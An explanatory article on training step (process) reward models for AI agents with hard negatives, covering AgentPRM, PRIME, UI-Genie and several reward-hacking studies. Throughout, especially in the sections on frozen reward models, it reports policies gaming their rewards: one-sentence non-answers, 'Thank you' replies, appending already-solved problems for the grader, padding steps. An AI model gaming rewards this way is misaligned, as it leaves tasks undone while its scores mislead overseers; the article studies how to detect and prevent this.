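# Adversarial Hard-Negative Training of Step Reward Models for Agents

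## Step reward models and the failures they score highly

A step reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each action an AI agent takes while working on a task. Papers usually call it a process reward model, or PRM. Developers use the scores to pick between candidate actions while an agent is running and to train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Some of the scores are wrong, which matters in training because an action that scores well but achieves nothing is rewarded as much as one that helps. Adversarial hard-negative training is one proposed remedy. Developers search for failures that the model scores highly, add them to its training data labelled as failures, retrain it, and repeat.

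The agents are language models that can act on something, such as a browser, a phone or a text game. The agent reads an observation (such as a web page), issues an action (such as a click), and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. One run on one task is a rollout, and the ordered record of its observations and actions is a trajectory. The model that chooses the actions is the policy. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) writes the policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, where the state is the whole history so far, not just the latest observation.

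It is also necessary to establish whether the agent completed the task. An outcome check tests this without relying on the step reward model. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, as *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes.

### A shopping trip that scores well

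Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. When the agent clicks "Buy", a program computes a reward between 0 and 1:

r = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

The purchase counts as a success only if r = 1. One instruction is to buy a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has puffy soles and costs under 90 dollars. The program checks for two attributes that are never listed for the agent, "waterproof" and "soft sole", and for one option, the colour. Here is an invented example of a trajectory an agent might produce and the scores a step reward model might give it.

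| Step | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a black and blue rain sneaker with a soft sole | 0.80 |
| 2 | Open an "all-weather" running shoe priced at $64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Select the colour black and blue | 0.85 |
| 4 | Buy | 0.95 |

Nothing in it looks foolish, but the shoe is not waterproof. The purchase meets only three of the four requirements, so r is 0.75 and the task has failed.

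Real agents do cruder versions of this. Yao and colleagues show a trajectory in which their trained agent was told to buy a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 inches square, in a gingko design. The agent searched, opened one product and clicked "Buy" without choosing a size or a design, and received a reward of 0.25. A human expert given the same instruction took 17 actions and received 1.0.

### What a step score means

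A score of 0.62 for opening the running shoe could mean two quite different things.

The score could be a value, meaning the chance that the task still ends in success, given this action and the policy that will choose the remaining ones. Choudhury defines the step reward model this way, as the function Q(s, a) from reinforcement learning, which is the expected outcome reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less. Without discounting, and with outcomes of 0 or 1, Q is the probability of success. The score could instead be a judgement of whether this step was a mistake, regardless of what happens afterwards.

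Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the difference between value and correctness matters in practice. A common way to label steps cheaply is the continuation rollout, a new run started from the middle of a trajectory to see whether success is still possible. They ran eight per step and counted a step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. This procedure measures value, even when the people using it want correctness. A model trained on 860,000 examples labelled this way averaged 40.1 out of 100 on an F1 measure of finding the erroneous step in a solution, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples averaged 56.5. But the rollout-trained model did slightly better at picking the best of eight finished answers, scoring 65.9% against 64.9%. These results come from mathematics,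 where a step is at least either right or wrong.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button and lose very little, so they score closeness to the goal and progress towards it instead of judging the action itself. (Choudhury's AgentPRM is a different system.) Other systems still judge the action. The model in *PRO-CUA* (2026) takes the instruction, the action history and the proposed action, and returns a binary score. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) prompt GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to score each web action from 0 to 1 before the agent executes it, based on how far it advances a checklist of sub-goals. Hard-negative training does not apply directly to this kind of judge, because it needs a scorer whose weights the developer can change.

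In the sneaker example, the two meanings differ at the middle step but agree at the last. Opening the wrong shoe is arguably a mistake, but its value may well be 0.6, since the policy could still go back. Buying the wrong shoe is a mistake and also has a value of zero, because the purchase ends the episode. So the 0.95 is an error under either meaning, while the 0.80 for the search is probably not an error. A failed trajectory can therefore contain good steps. For this reason, *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models on computer-use tasks, has annotators mark good actions inside failed trajectories and bad ones inside successful trajectories. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn on the browser's Do Not Track setting. The agent opened the right menus, never flipped the switch, and declared the task done. The paper sensibly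 scores the early steps as useful and the premature "done" as 0.

### From step scores to a trajectory score

Developers need a single score per trajectory to pick the best of several or to identify a high-scoring failure. They get it by aggregating the step scores, and the choice of aggregation rule can reverse the ranking. Two more invented trajectories, compared with the wrong-shoe one, illustrate this. In the first, the agent buys a shoe that meets every requirement, with step scores of 0.80, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.93. In the second, the agent searches (0.80), then opens and closes product pages for ten steps (0.70 each) and buys nothing.

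| Trajectory | Last step | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoe bought | 0.95 | 0.62 | 3.22 |
| Right shoe bought | 0.93 | 0.74 | 3.32 |
| Browsing, nothing bought | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7.80 |

The wrong-shoe trajectory ranks first when trajectories are scored by their last step, and lowest under the other two rules. Each rule ranks a different trajectory first, and the successful one ranks first only under the minimum.

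The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that if they are values, the last one already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying all the scores or taking their minimum makes little sense because the estimates depend on each other. Xi and colleagues accordingly rank trajectories by the final step's score. If the scores are judgements of correctness, the minimum or the product fits better, because one bad step can make a whole solution wrong. That reasoning comes from mathematics, and I would not apply it fully to agents. A good trajectory can include opening a wrong page and going back, and that mistake would lower the trajectory's minimum score.

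Summing has a more obvious problem, in that it rewards length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that received an independent reward for each step and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where a policy trained on summed step rewards drifted towards writing high-scoring "thinking" steps instead of solving the problem. Training on the minimum step reward greatly reduced this. Averaging is a milder fix. *SeekJudge* (2026) takes the mean of the step scores so that length alone does not raise a rollout's score. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) lists the sum and the mean as the typical choices for data-analysis agents.

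The rule for combining step scores also determines what a failed trajectory needs in order to score highly. A persuasive final action is enough if the rule takes the last step's score, but every step must score well if it takes the minimum.

### Why a confident mistake counts for more

Choudhury trains the step reward model with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting probabilities. Write p for the model's score and y for the label, 1 for success and 0 for failure (Choudhury also allows values in between, taken from average outcomes over rollouts). The loss on one step is

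L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Inside the model, the score starts as an unbounded number z, the logit, which a squashing function turns into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training nudges z in whatever direction lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient dL/dz. The chain rule gives that gradient in two pieces. The loss changes with the score at the rate (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the score changes with the logit at the rate p(1 − p). Multiply them and the awkward terms cancel:

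dL/dz = p − y

The gradient on the logit is the score minus the label. A failed purchase has the label y = 0, so its gradient equals its score. The gradient for a failure scored 0.95 is therefore 19 times as large as for one scored 0.05. The losses differ even more, at about 3.00 and 0.05. One gradient step on the logit, with a step size of 1, lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.88 and a score of 0.05 only to 0.048.

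This is the reason to look for hard examples instead of collecting more ordinary ones. Suppose a developer gathers a hundred failed purchases, and the model scores ninety-nine of them at 0.05 and one at 0.95. The gradients add up to 5.9, of which 4.95 comes from failures the model already scored correctly. Just seven failures scored at 0.95 would give a larger total, 6.65.

The factor of nineteen applies to the gradient at the logit. How far the model's weights move also depends on the input, and gradients from different examples can cancel or reinforce each other. A good step that scores 0.95 but is mislabeled 0 produces an equally large gradient in the wrong direction. Squared-error loss has a similar effect. Xi and colleagues use it for their value estimates, and the gradient on the model's output is again the prediction minus the target.

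### Hard negatives and near-miss failures

A hard negative is a failed step or trajectory that the current reward model scores as good. The same trajectory can stop being a hard negative after the model is retrained once. A near-miss failure is a failed trajectory that comes close to success by the true measure, whether or not the reward model scores it highly.

The sneaker purchase is both a near miss and a hard negative, because it scored 0.75 on the outcome check and 0.95 from the reward model. The pillow cover purchase scored only 0.25 on the outcome check, so it was not a near miss, but it would still be a hard negative if a reward model scored it at 0.9. A sneaker purchase that failed only on waterproofing would be a near miss, but it would not be useful as a hard negative if the reward model scored it at 0.1.

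Papers do not distinguish hard negatives from near misses. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for agent reward models, builds some of its "hard negatives" by making small edits to top-scoring trajectories, and describes the results as near misses. Such edits are reasonable guesses at what will confuse a reward model, but the developer has to score the edited trajectories to find out whether they confuse a particular one. For its most harmful actions, *CUARewardBench* chooses ones that reduce the chance of success but that a policy is still likely to take. This criterion is closer to what goes wrong in practice, but it also doesn't use the reward model's score.

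### Refreshing and attacking

High-scoring failures become more of a problem as a system optimises harder against the scores. Xi and colleagues tested this kind of optimisation on WebShop with a small policy of half a billion parameters. The policy searched over several candidate actions at each step, and a learned model that judged only final outcomes chose which to keep. Widening the search from keeping two candidates and expanding two to eight of each cut the success rate from 19.5% to 8.0%. With their own step reward model, the same widening raised success from 30.5% to 62.5%. They suggest false positives or reward hacking as possible causes of such declines. The test had only 100 tasks, but one would expect a decline, because more candidates give more chances of finding one that the model wrongly scores highly.

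Reinforcement learning searches even harder, and training can reach over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true success falls, as Choudhury observed in a text game. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. This keeps the policy near behaviour the reward model has seen, but it also makes the policy change more slowly.

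The reward model can also be updated, either by refreshing or by attacking. Refreshing means retraining it on labelled rollouts of the current policy. Because the policy has been learning to raise its score, its rollouts will contain some hard negatives, but only those the policy happens to have reached. Attacking means building a search procedure or a trained model, the attacker, to produce hard negatives. One cycle of finding them, adding them to the data and retraining the reward model is a round. An attacker doesn't need to be good at the task, but the failures it produces need to be realistic. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an agent cannot feed its reward model arbitrary inputs, only observations it can bring about in its environment. An attacker that can write any text may therefore find failures that no agent would reach.

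The idea goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which suggested that the reward function could itself be an agent, looking for high-scoring situations that a human would label as poor. The paper added that this agent would have to be more powerful, in a "somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

Whether attacking is worthwhile depends on two things. The first is whether the attacker eventually stops finding weaknesses in the reward model, or whether each round of retraining creates new ones while fixing the old. The second is how attacking compares with refreshing when both use the same amount of rollouts, outcome checks and training. No published study seems to have run the full loop on a web or tool-using agent and made that comparison, so much of the evidence has to come from mathematics and chat models.

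## Refreshing on ordinary rollouts: AgentPRM

AgentPRM provides the best evidence on how well refreshing works for agents when there is no attacker. Choudhury built and tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent issues commands such as "go to shelf 1", reads what happens, and has 30 actions to finish. The game supplies the outcome check.

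### One iteration

The policy and the step reward model both start from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The policy first learns to imitate example trajectories. AgentPRM then repeats three stages: collect rollouts, fit the reward model to them, and train the policy against the reward model.

For the rollouts, Choudhury runs the current policy 10,000 times, with several attempts at each task so that the same situations recur. Every action then gets a target, which is the average return of the rollouts that took it:

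Q̂(s, a) = (1 / |G(s, a)|) × Σ (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

Here the sum runs over G(s, a), the set of rollouts that took action a in state s, t is the step at which they took it, r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. In ALFWorld the reward comes only at the end, so without discounting Q̂ is the fraction of those rollouts that succeeded. If ten rollouts start with "go to countertop 1" and six of them complete the task, the target for that first action is 0.6.

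These averages soon cover very few rollouts. A state is the whole history, so two rollouts share a state only if everything before it matched, and Choudhury notes that few states recur. Late in a game, a rollout is often the only one in its state, so the target is that rollout's own result. A sensible tenth command gets a target of 0 if the agent makes a mistake at the twentieth that causes the rollout to fail. The method is appealing because it needs no continuation rollouts or tree search, so many games can run in parallel without waiting for each other.

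The reward model learns the targets by cross-entropy, and the policy then trains by online DPO (direct preference optimisation). It proposes two responses in the same state, the reward model ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked one more likely. The goal of this stage is

π_i = argmax over π of E[Q(s, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_{i−1})

where π_{i−1} is the policy that produced the rollouts and β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

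In this formula, the states come from the stored rollouts and only the actions are new. The game never executes those actions during this stage, so if the policy proposes an odd action that the reward model overrates, nothing corrects the score until the next iteration. Refreshing then finds the hard negative, because the new policy plays real games and the odd action gets a target based on how they ended.

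The penalty also keeps the policy close to its immediate predecessor, whose rollouts the reward model learned from, whereas developers often keep it close to the policy they started with. Because this reference policy changes at each iteration, the policy can move far from its starting point over three iterations without having to move far on the scores of any one reward model.

### Success by iteration

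Choudhury tested each policy on 134 games that differed from the training games. The table also gives results for using the reward model to select responses. At every turn, the policy samples 16 responses and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. Each row uses the reward model used to train that policy, except the top row, which uses the one fitted to the starting policy's rollouts.

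| Policy | Success | Games won (of 134) | Success, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 87 | 67.9% |
| After iteration 1 | 73.9% | 99 | 84.3% |
| After iteration 2 | 85.8% | 115 | 88.8% |
| After iteration 3 | 88.1% | 118 | 91.0% |

For comparison, GPT-4o with a prompt and no training won 65.7% of the games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 76.1%. Both were strong models when the paper came out and presumably far larger than 3 billion parameters.

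So refreshing works, at least in this game. Within each iteration, success climbs and then levels off, which Choudhury attributes to over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model lets success climb again. The last iteration succeeded in only three more games, less than the standard error of about four games for a test of this size, so it is hard to say whether it helped. Choudhury suspects that the small model had reached its limit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in reward models built on human feedback, where repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but each round helps less than the one before.

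The slowdown may also arise because refreshing takes its negatives from the policy's own failures, which become rarer as the policy improves. A policy that succeeds 65% of the time fails in about 3,500 of 10,000 rollouts, while one that succeeds 86% of the time fails in about 1,400. (Success on the training games may differ somewhat from success on the test games.) The later failures should be more informative, because they come from a policy that has learned to score well, but the developer must still run 10,000 games to collect them. An attacker would not run short of failures in this way, because it is designed to produce them.

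Better scores may not explain the whole improvement. After iteration 1, the policy had still not learned all it could from the first reward model, although further training against that model was supposedly no longer useful. In the second row of the table, using the same reward model to choose among 16 responses from this policy raised success from 73.9% to 84.3%, nearly as much as another full iteration.

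Two further experiments suggest the same thing, and neither changed the reward model. Starting from the same policy, Choudhury drew half of the training states from an expert's games, and success peaked at 82%. Success reached 84% when a line added to the prompt told the agent to explore different strategies during training. Part of the benefit of a new iteration may therefore come from new states to practise on, and a comparison between refreshing and attacking would have to control for this.

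### Over-optimisation in the text game

The clearest case of over-optimisation comes from a run with a reward model fitted to 10,000 rollouts. Success rose to 82%, then began to fall after 400 training steps and ended at 70%, while the reward model's average score on validation data kept rising. On a test of 134 games, that drop would be about 16 games. The main runs stopped at 400 steps, about when success began to fall in this run.

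Choudhury considered two possible causes of the over-optimisation. The policy might have moved too far from the behaviour the reward model had learned from, or the reward model might have seen too few rollouts to begin with. To test the second, the paper sets out to compare reward models fitted to 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts, but it plots learned reward against success only for the smaller number. The 70,000-rollout models appear in a separate experiment on loss functions, in which predicting a value for each action and predicting which of two actions is better gave similar success. The amount of data in the main experiment is also unclear, because the set-up describes 10,000 rollouts per iteration but a later passage says the policy that reached 73.9% came from 70,000. It is therefore still unknown how much over-optimisation a developer could prevent just by collecting more ordinary data,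 which matters because that is the obvious, easier alternative to using an attacker.

A different run shows that some of the damage has nothing to do with exploitation. Again with 10,000 rollouts, a policy that began at 64% fell to 32% before climbing back. Choudhury blames noise in the reward model. The remedy was to mix in a second signal, from a reference policy that won about 65% of games:

target = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × A(s, a)

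A(s, a) is the reference policy's advantage, meaning how much better action a is than what that policy would do on average in state s. Its estimate used 70,000 rollouts. With α at 0.5, success rose steadily to 82%. More data seems to have made training steadier here, although the extra data came from another policy and was used in a different way. Noise also makes some scores too high and others too low. Hard negatives can correct the scores of failures that the model overrates, but not those of good actions that it underrates, and this underrating can just as easily make a policy unlearn good habits.

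Choudhury tried to detect over-optimisation without playing out more games by using an ensemble, a set of reward models fitted to different parts of the data. If a policy exploits a quirk of one model, the others should score it lower, but the scores of all the models rose together. A plausible explanation is that every model had learned from rollouts of the same policy and so lacked the same examples. Disagreement within the ensemble did not reveal over-optimisation, though it might still guide an attacker that searches for it deliberately. The remaining option is to measure the success rate itself, which is easy in ALFWorld but not in a live web shop.

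### InversePRM, a contest without an attacker

The same paper contains a second system, InversePRM, which looks more like adversarial training. It is meant for tasks with no outcome check, where the developer has only demonstrations from an expert. The reward model learns to score the expert's moves above the policy's, and the policy learns to raise its score. Choudhury writes this as a game between a reward function r and a policy π:

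min over π, max over r: E_expert[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)]

To get a step reward model out of this, InversePRM rewrites the reward for a single step as a difference between two values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

A step's own contribution is its value minus the value of the next step, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. A squashing function turns this difference into a probability, which training moves towards 1 for the expert's transitions and towards 0 for the policy's own. The negatives come from every policy so far, because without the old ones the reward model could go back to overrating behaviour it had already learned to score low.

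Choudhury collected 10,000 demonstrations from the expert, an 8-billion-parameter model that won 91.0% of games. A policy trained only to imitate them won 63.4%. InversePRM won 82.8% after one iteration and 86.6% after two, compared with 73.9% and 85.8% for AgentPRM. The demonstrations therefore gave InversePRM a large early lead, but it shrank to a single game by the second iteration.

The structure resembles a generative adversarial network, where one model generates fakes and another learns to detect them. Here the policy acts as the generator, and the method needs no separate attacker because ordinary training already optimizes the policy for high scores.

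The labels are where it departs from hard-negative training. InversePRM labels a move by who made it, regardless of whether the task succeeded. If the policy finds its own way to heat the mug and shelve it, those moves still count as negatives. Suppose a certain move makes up a share e of the expert's data and a share l of the policy's, with equal amounts of each, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to "expert". The expected loss on that move is

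−e ln p − l ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = e / (e + l). When the policy makes the move as often as the expert, p is one half and the learned reward for the step is zero. So as the policy approaches the expert, the reward for moves they share fades. This gives the contest a natural end point, but because the policy is rewarded for imitating the expert, it would lose reward for finding a better route. With an outcome check, a successful move keeps its high label however often the opponent makes it. InversePRM is good evidence that a policy can supply useful negatives for its own reward model, but only indirect evidence about negatives from an attacker.

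### Frozen and refreshed reward models in mathematics

AgentPRM has no run in which the policy keeps training on new states while the reward model stays frozen. Such a run is needed to separate the effect of better scores from the effect of more training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind for mathematics in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Their system, PRIME, updates the reward model at every training step, which takes some extra computing time but no extra labels.

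It can do this because of an unusual design. The reward model is itself a language model, with probabilities π_φ, and its score for an answer y is a comparison with a fixed reference model:

r(y) = β ln [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a language model writes one at a time). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score for the whole answer splits into one term per token:

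r(y_t) = β ln [π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)]

If the reward model gives a token twice the probability that the reference gives it, that token scores β ln 2. Training adjusts only the total, so that correct answers get high totals and wrong answers low ones, and the per-token scores are a by-product. The developer needs to know only whether each final answer was right. Because the individual steps have no labels, the model's scores for them are inferred from many right and wrong answers.

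Cui and colleagues compared three reward models during policy training. Two started as copies of a reward model that had trained on an additional 500,000 examples from other language models. They froze one copy and updated the other on the policy's own answers. The third started as a copy of the reference model, so it initially gave every token a score of zero (the logarithm of 1), and it learned entirely from the policy's answers during the run.

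Cui and colleagues tested the reward models by pairing correct answers with wrong ones and checking how well the scores separated them. The frozen model started out accurate and got steadily worse, while both updated models improved. The policy did better with the updated copy than with the frozen one, and best with the reward model that started with no reward training. Half a million examples from other models helped less than a modest number from the policy being trained. Cui and colleagues conjecture that the last reward model worked best because it and the policy started as the same model, which reduced the mismatch between them.

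I expect this result to hold in the same direction for agents, since the cause (a policy that changes while its reward model stays fixed) is the same, but the effect may differ in size. PRIME's policy received the true outcome reward throughout, which limits the harm that bad step scores can do. Answers to mathematics problems can also be checked easily and almost immediately. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the design to agents by scoring whole actions instead of tokens, relative to the policy from the previous update. It trains on pairs of trajectories for the same task, so that the better trajectory gets the higher total score. The paper notes that PRIME works only where outcomes are binary, which would exclude graded rewards like the 0.75 for the wrong sneaker.

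### What ordinary training finds in a frozen model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed the true outcome reward and trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters using only the scores of a public step reward model as the reward. The policy trained on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition, with no instruction to look for weaknesses in the reward model. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

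One of the reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success at each step, so a solution's reward was the score of its last step. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, which raised the average reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%.

The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to detect mistakes, so the reward was the lowest score of any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with only one sentence, which stated that it was going to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, and by stopping there the policy avoided making one later.

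The rule for combining step scores seems to have shaped both exploits. Scoring a trajectory by its last step rewards the policy for sounding nearly finished, while scoring it by its worst step makes saying nothing the safest option. The browsing trajectory in the sneaker example is the shopping agent's version of saying nothing, since it bought nothing but did well under the minimum rule.

Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the Skywork policy's gain came from its writing style. They took the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which were not in its training data, and had a language model reword them without changing the mathematics. If the gain came from the mathematics, the scores should have stayed the same.

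| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of it, or 43%. The paper attributes this share to style. The figure may be slightly too high, since rewording ordinary solutions also lowered the score of a larger Skywork model, though only by about 0.02 on average. The paper calls the remaining 57% the content component. That name is slightly misleading because, with accuracy near zero, this component must consist largely of incorrect mathematics that the reward model rates highly.

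The policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so it could hardly earn reward by solving them correctly, and almost any increase in reward had to come from false positives. AgentPRM's starting policy, by contrast, already won 65% of its games. The paper also attacked the reward models directly, and they differed widely in how easily an optimiser could raise their scores for flawed solutions.

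Stronger policies also fail, but it takes longer. Cheng and colleagues trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters against a frozen step reward model that they had built from human labels. With summed step rewards, training collapsed at step 25. Using the minimum step reward instead of the sum delayed the problem until about step 270, when the learned reward rose and true accuracy dropped sharply. By then the policy was answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without any information about later steps, so it accepts a harmless opening even if nothing follows. Every run that relied on the reward model alone ended in this kind of reward hacking.

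The frozen model was useful before that point. The best checkpoint averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 48.3% that Cheng and colleagues got by training on correct answers alone. When they supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems (about 800 of 8,000), the hacking largely stopped and the average rose to 53.3%. A small number of outcome checks may therefore greatly reduce hacking and improve accuracy, even when the reward model never changes.

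Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a different type of frozen reward model, which writes out a judgement of each step. Their policy learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved, which the reward model would grade instead. It also split easy operations into many tiny steps when the reward depended on the fraction of correct steps, and put the whole solution into one step when the reward was divided by the number of steps. They blocked these exploits with format rules and changes to the reward, and the resulting policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for training on correct answers. This is the best argument for leaving a reward model frozen, but the approach depends on people noticing each exploit and writing a rule against it, which hard-negative training is supposed to automate. Both Rahman and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues list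 updating the reward model along with the policy as future work.

For agents that use tools, the closest evidence comes from video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to cut film trailers, using an outcome score for the finished edit and a step score from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a prompted general-purpose model. At first the step scores improved the agent's use of tools. Later it reasoned at excessive length and repeated unnecessary tool calls, and its step scores kept rising while its outcome scores and task completion rate fell. This happened even though the agent received a true signal on every rollout, since the outcome score had twice the weight of the step score throughout. The result seems to conflict with the success of a few correct answers in mathematics. One difference is that an editing task can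 take more than 60 turns, which gives the agent many chances to collect step rewards.

Zhao and colleagues remedied this by reducing the weight of the step score to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. This approach scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone, and 0.293 compared with 0.201 on the longest tasks. A developer who has a reliable outcome check for every rollout can therefore benefit from step scores early in training and then drop them. This option is less attractive when outcome checks are scarce, which is often why someone wants a step reward model. The judge was a prompted model with fixed weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether refreshing a trained judge would have worked better.

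### How late refreshing finds out

Refreshing would have easily caught most of these exploits. One policy, for example, answered every problem with one sentence. Any developer who sampled it at step 100 and compared its answers with the correct ones would have found a hard negative on the first try. They wouldn't have needed to search for one, because reinforcement learning had already found the exploit.

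Ten thousand rollouts of that policy would contain the same hard negative ten thousand times. Retraining on them would teach the reward model that this sentence is worthless and very little else. The developer would then have to go back to an earlier policy, train again, and wait for the next exploit to take over. Refreshing more often helps, since the policy has less time to settle on one exploit. PRIME refreshes at every step, AgentPRM every 400. In one run Cheng and colleagues describe, with the step rewards doubled, training went from normal to collapse within five updates. The immediate cause was that the answer checker had accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct, so a refresh using the same checker would also have given them good labels.

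Frequent refreshing is practical when a rollout is a page of algebra, but much less so when it is a long browser session. An attacker could be useful in the second case, but it would have to find failures before the policy adopts them, or find a wider variety of failures than a policy that has already settled on one.

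## Mining and editing negatives for phone agents: UI-Genie

Developers can make negatives from data they already have, which gives them a wider variety of failures without training an attacker. They can corrupt recordings of successful tasks, or run the current reward model on a pool of wrong actions and keep the ones it accepts. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) uses both methods to train UI-Genie-RM, a step reward model for agents that operate Android phones.

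### Inputs and the "terminate" action

UI-Genie-RM starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images. For each candidate action, it receives the user's goal, the current screen, the five most recent screenshots and the history of actions. For older steps, it gets only short descriptions that the agent wrote at the time, such as "Access Categories & Budget section". The history matters because one screen shows little of the task. For example, if the agent has to copy a headline from a news app into a notes app, the notes screen doesn't show which words to type.

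The model answers with one of two special tokens, meaning correct or wrong, and learns by the usual cross-entropy loss.

An agent in this system ends a run with a "terminate" action that declares success or failure. UI-Genie-RM evaluates this action like any other, so when the agent declares success, the model evaluates whether that was correct given everything the agent had done. The same model can therefore score both single steps and whole trajectories.

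### Three sources of negatives

Xiao and colleagues started from three public collections of recorded phone tasks (AndroidControl, AMEX and AndroidLab) and produced 458,000 labelled examples, a little over half of them negative.

The simplest negatives are an agent's own mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained a first agent on the recordings, sampled its actions at the recorded screens, and compared them with the recorded actions. An action passed if its type matched, any tap landed inside the right element, and any typed text meant the same thing. Otherwise it became a negative.

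UI-Genie creates negatives for judging whole runs by corrupting successful trajectories. It cuts some short, replaces parts of others with actions from a different task in the same app, and continues others after the task is complete. The added steps imitate an agent that doesn't detect that it has finished.

The mined negatives come from AMEX, which includes descriptions of what the elements on each screen do. A language model turned these descriptions into candidate actions. Xiao and colleagues then trained a first version of the reward model on the agent's checked actions alone, and kept the candidates that this version wrongly accepted. These are hard negatives in the strict sense, because the reward model itself misjudged them. Mining takes little compute, since each candidate needs only one pass through the reward model and no phone has to run. But the candidates come from a fixed pool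 of recorded screens, so mining can find a bad tap on one of those screens but not a run that goes wrong gradually over ten steps.

Mining also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose a pool of 1,000 supposed negatives includes 50 actions that are fine. If the reward model accepts 90% of the fine actions and 20% of the wrong ones, mining keeps 45 fine actions and 190 wrong ones, and the share of bad labels rises from 5% to 19%. Such errors are likely whenever actions are labelled by whether they match a recording, because a phone often offers two ways to do the same thing. *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which labels actions by a similar comparison, gives an example in which tapping a Back icon and pressing the system's Back button have the same effect, but only one counts as correct.

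How useful the three sources are depends partly on how hard their negatives are. *MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a phone system, measured this with negatives of three grades of difficulty. The easiest came from swapping the instruction for an incompatible one or joining segments of different tasks. The moderate ones were actions by other agents that had misunderstood what to do. The hardest were errors by the system's own agent, found by comparing its actions with recorded ones. The table gives the percentage of cases that each reward model classified correctly.

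| Reward model | Swapped or stitched | Other agents' misunderstandings | Own agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 87.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 74.3 | 58.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 93.1 | 97.3 | 66.7 |

GPT-4o recognised most of the artificial errors but did worse than chance on the agent's own errors, which are the kind that occur in practice. Corrupted trajectories therefore look like the least valuable of UI-Genie's negatives, at least for scoring single actions, though UI-Genie uses them mainly to judge whole runs, which this test didn't cover. When Li and colleagues added explicit operational knowledge to their trained model, its accuracy on the agent's errors rose from 66.7% to 96.1%, so more hard negatives may not always be the solution. The model had apparently lacked information about how the apps work, which a model learns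 slowly from negatives alone.

Wang and colleagues go further and reject corrupted trajectories as unrealistic. They trained their own reward model only on real agents' actions. Using it to choose among eight actions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's step success on AndroidControl by 2.8 points, compared with 0.3 points when UI-Genie-RM chose among ten. The comparison is loose because the agent's initial success rate was 60.6% in their test and 64.9% in the UI-Genie test.

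### Three rounds of self-improvement

After this initial training, Xiao and colleagues ran the agent in a live Android environment and used the results to retrain both models. They did this three times:

1. The first round used task instructions from the existing datasets.
2. For the second round, a language model wrote new instructions for the apps.
3. The third round combined tasks that had failed earlier with handwritten ones that needed more than ten steps.

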